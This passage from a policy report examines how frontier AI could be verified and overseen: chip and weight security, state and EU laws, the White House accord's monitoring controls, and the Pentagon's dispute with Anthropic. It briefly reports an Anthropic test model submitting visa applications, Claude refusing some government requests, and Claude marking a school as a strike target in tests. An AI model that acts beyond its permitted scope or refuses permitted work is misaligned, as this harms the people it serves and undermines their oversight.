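A closed facility could reduce this conflict by doing the checking and reporting only whether the company passed. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed instruments that could measure plutonium from weapons without revealing the weapons' design. Inspectors would have seen only a pass or a fail, but the governments never put the system into use. Both sides would also need to trust an AI facility's chips and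 software, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

A zero-knowledge proof could in theory avoid the need for such a facility. It shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But *Beyond Training* reports that such proofs need far too much computing power to be practical for frontier models. A proof about a piece of code also doesn't show that a live system is running that code, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

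The United States and China are far from inspecting each other's data centres. They agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Experts told VOA that the talks might produce a way to report dangerous incidents but probably not comprehensive rules. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows.

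Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, are more hopeful. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, they argue that verification could widen the scope for cooperation by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. If so, it makes sense to develop verification tools before there is a treaty to check. Ansari suggests designing them, as the IAEA does, to reveal tampering, because making tampering impossible is much harder. That standard is reasonable for large training runs, which take months and leave many traces. It is less reassuring for claims about who has access, since a single undetected use could do serious harm.

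### Why verification depends on guarding the weights

The evidence described here covers only the machines that inspectors know about. If someone steals the weights and runs them elsewhere, the company can pass every check while outsiders use the model without safeguards. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. Many measures serve both purposes, since a site with few copies of the weights, few exits and only approved code is harder to steal from and easier to inspect.

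Verification also creates new targets. The checking facility and the server that recomputes answers each hold a copy of the model, and the stored traffic contains customers' requests. A state might agree to inspections mainly to get its people near these targets.

No claim about who has access to an open-weight model can hold after its release. An agreement between the United States and China could cover how Moonshot or DeepSeek trains and tests a model before publishing it, but after that inspectors could watch only the large data centres that run it.

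## Giving public authorities the power to check, and checking them

Inspectors can count chips and test logs only if someone gives them access. A company that invites its own assessors can narrow their questions or decline to invite them back. A public authority can avoid this problem if the law allows it to demand evidence and punish refusal. But governments also buy frontier models and use them in secret, so someone has to check the governments too.

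### Who can compel what

The first table compares the main laws with the voluntary arrangement in Britain.

| Law and enforcing body | Duty on the company | Evidence the authority gets | What the public sees | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (Office of Emergency Services; attorney general) | Publish and follow a safety plan; report serious incidents | Incident reports, normally within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | The plan and a report on each new model, with redactions | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
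| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (state process for validating AI auditors) | None directly, because the rules are for auditors | Information about auditors | Which auditors the state recognises | Falls on auditors | Signed by October 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 (attorney general) | Publish a safety plan; report incidents; have an outside audit | Incident reports and audit results | The plan | Civil penalties | Audits from January 2028 |
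| New York, RAISE Act (new office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general) | Much the same as SB 53 | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of risks | The plan, with redactions | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act (European Commission's AI Office) | Assess and reduce severe risks; report incidents; secure the model | Documents on demand; its own tests of the model | Summaries, where needed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
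| UK AI Security Institute | None | Whatever companies offer | Test results that AISI chooses to publish | None | 2023 |

The second table shows whether each one covers the theft of weights and the use of models inside the company.

| Law or body | Weight security | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes, the plan must describe it | Yes, the plan must cover its risks |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | No direct duty | No direct duty |
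| SB 315 | As far as the company's plan covers it | As far as the company's plan covers it |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in most detail | Partly, since the act covers models that a company puts on the market |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Only if the company offers access |

American state laws mostly require companies to describe their own precautions, and neither California nor New York sends inspectors to check whether the descriptions are true. Illinois also requires an audit, but only of whether the company follows its plan. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes California's auditor rules as a validation process for AI auditors. These rules could make audits like the one Illinois requires more trustworthy.

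The EU's rules on security are more specific. The act requires adequate protection for the most capable models and the buildings that house them, and the security chapter of its code of practice explains how a company can provide it. A company that signs the code must name the attackers its defences are meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. This corresponds roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale. The company must also track every device that holds the weights. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act, but can show in another way that it does.

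The size of the penalty matters too. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about ten minutes' revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover is $1.5 billion. Suppose the company could save $100 million by skipping a safety measure, with a 10% chance of being caught and fined the maximum. The expected fine would be $100,000 for one violation in California and $150 million in the EU, so only the EU's fine would make the measure cheaper than skipping it. Bad publicity and lawsuits add to the pressure in both places.

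The state laws may not last. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, the White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Congress has not enacted it. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would introduce outside evaluations and stronger risk management.

### The American federal position

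Federal policy relies on developers cooperating voluntarily. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invites them to show the government their models early. The order also directs the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and cyber defence, to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, as SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) reports. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered", according to the law firm Pillsbury. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

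Because 30 days is the maximum access period, a developer that offers three days, or none, breaks no rule. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the order with an earlier draft that allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14. Trump had planned to sign a broader version in May but put it off, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The signed order requires no licence or advance approval. It also does little about a model that a company keeps for its own use, because the access period depends on a planned release.

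On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that commits the companies to four layers of control:

1. controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems unexpectedly
2. an internal team that checks those controls and fixes any problems
3. an independent outside auditor that checks them again
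4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the work.

According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement.

On 3 December the companies and the White House set deadlines, CNA (2026) reports. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

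That gives them 28 days to hire an auditor, which is enough time to sign a contract but not to check much. METR needed 11 weeks to answer one question about Anthropic's research. The four layers, as described, deal with how models behave, and don't require anyone to check whether a thief could copy the weights or whether an executive has a private version of a model. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centres run other companies' models, are not among them.

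Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to report. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but Hindustan Times reports that the charter proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to report break-ins and attempts to bypass safeguards.

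### Should companies police themselves?

Supporters of self-policing can point to its speed. The accord promises an outside auditor by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois will require one. Companies can change a voluntary standard within weeks when models improve, while a legislature may take years to correct a bad rule. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also warns that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Large companies can afford compliance departments more easily than start-ups can.

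Self-policing has worked in a dangerous industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its experts inspect member plants and share their ratings with the industry's executives. Plant owners cooperate partly because an accident at one plant could shut them all down. AI companies have a similar reason to worry about each other, because a disaster caused by one company's model could bring harsh rules for all of them.

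However, the nuclear institute works alongside a public regulator that can close a plant. The accord's signatories face no such threat if they miss a deadline, and the accord does not bind competitors that have not signed it. A company that delays a model because its auditor found a problem may lose customers to one that never signed. Most of the harm from a stolen or misused model would also fall on people who have no say in the accord. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, told CNN that the administration's task force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

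Cooperation among competitors also carries a legal risk. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. A company following a clear legal requirement would be legally safer than one following a private agreement with its rivals.

Existing law gives voluntary promises some force. The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers, possibly including one that advertises safety controls it doesn't use. It has opened an investigation into several AI companies and is expected to demand documents and testimony from executives. But this power works best against specific promises, because it is hard to prove that a company lied when it said only that it takes safety seriously.

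Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may allow the industry to set up its own regulator. American stockbrokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. It can fine or expel brokers, most firms that deal with the public must join, and the SEC must approve its rules. An AI version would be much stronger than the accord if membership were compulsory and a public body oversaw it, but without those features it would add only a permanent office.

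### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The state also controls frontier AI, and a 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Claude showed how hard it is for a supplier to limit what the state does with it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains a detailed public account of the dispute.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

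On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use a Cold War-era law to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label.

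The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a commander cannot rely on a tool that may refuse a lawful task. Emil Michael, its technology chief, says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. In an emergency, that delay could lead to deaths. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record also describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments and classified documents.

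Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael giving a broader reason on CNBC in November. He said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Lin mentions only the two remaining limits in her account of the negotiations, so either the terms are wider than her order suggests or Michael described them loosely.

Anthropic argues that its models are not yet reliable enough to choose targets alone, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It says it has never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

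Later evidence supports its doubts about reliability but also reflects badly on Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals. Researchers showed models satellite images of a site in Minab, Iran, where a US strike in February had hit a primary school and killed more than 150 people. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of trials, more often than any other model. The models rarely refused, and no safety filter blocked a request. The tests don't show that Claude played any part in the real strike.

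The Pentagon used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the courts have reached different results on them. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. On 27 August, Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its criticism. The Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

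The second law is broader because it covers anyone who could disrupt or manipulate a system. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision under that law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

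Both rulings can be right about the definitions, since the laws differ. They are harder to reconcile on free speech, because the appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because of contract terms, not to punish criticism.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that companies will avoid building safeguards if the Pentagon can exclude them for having one it dislikes (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

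On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably take the case. The court had announced no decision by early December, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Other federal agencies can use it.

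Even if Anthropic won completely, its limits would be weak because they exist only in the contract. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and cannot change or switch off a model once it is running on the department's systems. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A limit written by Congress would bind every supplier, and it would answer the Pentagon's fair complaint that nobody elected Anthropic's executives.

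### What overseers can see when use is secret

A law against misuse needs someone who can discover when an agency breaks it. Courts are poorly placed to do this because someone must first bring a case, and people rarely know that a secret programme has affected them. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. Months later, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that a secret court had been approving the collection of Americans' phone records in bulk. An ordinary appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection. The Anthropic case reached the courts only because a company had been harmed in public, and the judges reviewed a purchasing decision rather than how soldiers or spies had used the model.

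Legislatures can demand secret briefings and withhold funding. But few members see the most sensitive programmes, and those who do cannot discuss them openly. They also depend on what agencies choose to tell them. The law required Hegseth to explain his decision on Anthropic to congressional committees, including why milder measures would not work. Lin found that his letters described no milder measures he had considered.

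Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, have the most access. They have a legal right to their agency's records, including classified ones, and can interview staff. But the defence secretary can stop an investigation to protect national security, though Congress must then receive an explanation. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

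An inspector general could start with existing records. According to Lin's order, the government version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score that Anthropic cannot see. Suppose an agency sends 10 million prompts a month and one in 10,000 gets a high score. Reviewing those 1,000 prompts at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours a month, which is less than the working hours of two full-time reviewers.

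An inspector who looked only at high scores would miss some abuses. Mass surveillance may consist of millions of prompts that each look like routine office work, so the inspector also needs totals, such as how many Americans' records the model searched and under what legal authority. The agency should not be able to edit the log, and the hashing methods for company logs can solve that problem here too.

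Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a useful precedent. A minister who authorises the interception of someone's messages normally needs a senior judge's approval before it begins. The commissioner's inspectors then examine the agencies' records and publish an annual report with the secrets removed. A similar body could approve new uses of AI on citizens' data before they start. It would be less suitable for battlefield decisions made in minutes, where review afterwards is more realistic.

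### When the customer is also the overseer

The June order lets the NSA decide which models the government should examine, using tests that outsiders cannot see. But the NSA has its own uses for a model that finds flaws, and it once kept secret the Windows flaw behind WannaCry. Lin cites April news reports that the agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos, although the department it belongs to had declared Anthropic a risk.

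Michael has an even clearer conflict of interest. He wrote the memo that justified labelling Anthropic a risk, and he runs the Pentagon office that wants better AI. He is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and will build the system through which AI companies report their incidents. Anthropic would have to report its most embarrassing incidents to an official it is fighting in court. That may tempt any company in a dispute with the Pentagon to report as little as it can.

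These agencies would be useful because they know what foreign spies can do, employ some of the government's best hackers and already have secure buildings. A new civilian body would have to borrow that expertise for years.

The United States had the same problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated it, and critics said it neglected safety to help reactors get built. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For AI, the NSA could keep running its tests while a civilian body chooses the models, receives the incident reports and decides who else learns about the flaws. CAISI could be the start of such a body, since it already has voluntary testing agreements with major developers (Davis Wright Tremaine (2026)), but it would need legal powers and protection from departments that might object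 to its decisions.

### What bank and nuclear inspectors can teach

Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners, and many proposals for an AI treaty borrow from the IAEA's nuclear inspections. Bank examiners and IAEA inspectors both get their power from something that AI evaluators lack.

| | Bank examiners | IAEA inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Banks need a charter and deposit insurance | States promise by treaty to accept inspection |
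| Access | Any records, with staff permanently at the largest banks | Declared sites, and more in states that have accepted extra checks |
| If they find a problem | Orders, fines or closure | A report to the UN Security Council |
| Useful for AI | A right to enter without an invitation | Counting something physical, such as chips |
| Hard to copy | AI companies need no charter to operate | Weights can be copied, while plutonium cannot |

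Supervisors can have access to a bank and still fail to get its problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. They had found many of its weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly. An AI inspector would need deadlines, with a penalty for missing them that applies automatically unless someone publicly decides otherwise.

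Banks have also been able to choose a friendlier supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide nearly failed the next year, and Congress later abolished the office. The accord repeats part of this mistake by letting each company hire its own auditor instead of having an independent body assign one.

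Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to some undeclared sites. AI inspectors would likewise need the right to visit data centres that a company has not declared.

The IAEA's power is weakest over the states with the most dangerous weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose to offer. Two of the five, the United States and China, also lead in AI. They might accept more inspection of AI companies than of their own military systems, but that would leave domestic overseers to check the most secret uses.

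Requiring a licence to train or run frontier models would give an AI inspector the kind of power that bank charters give bank regulators. It would also give the government a powerful threat. If Anthropic had needed a licence in February 2026, Hegseth's colleagues could have threatened the whole company instead of just its government business. A licensing law would therefore have to list the permitted reasons for refusal, leave the decision to an agency that doesn't buy the models, and let the company keep operating while a court hears its appeal, unless the agency can show an immediate danger.
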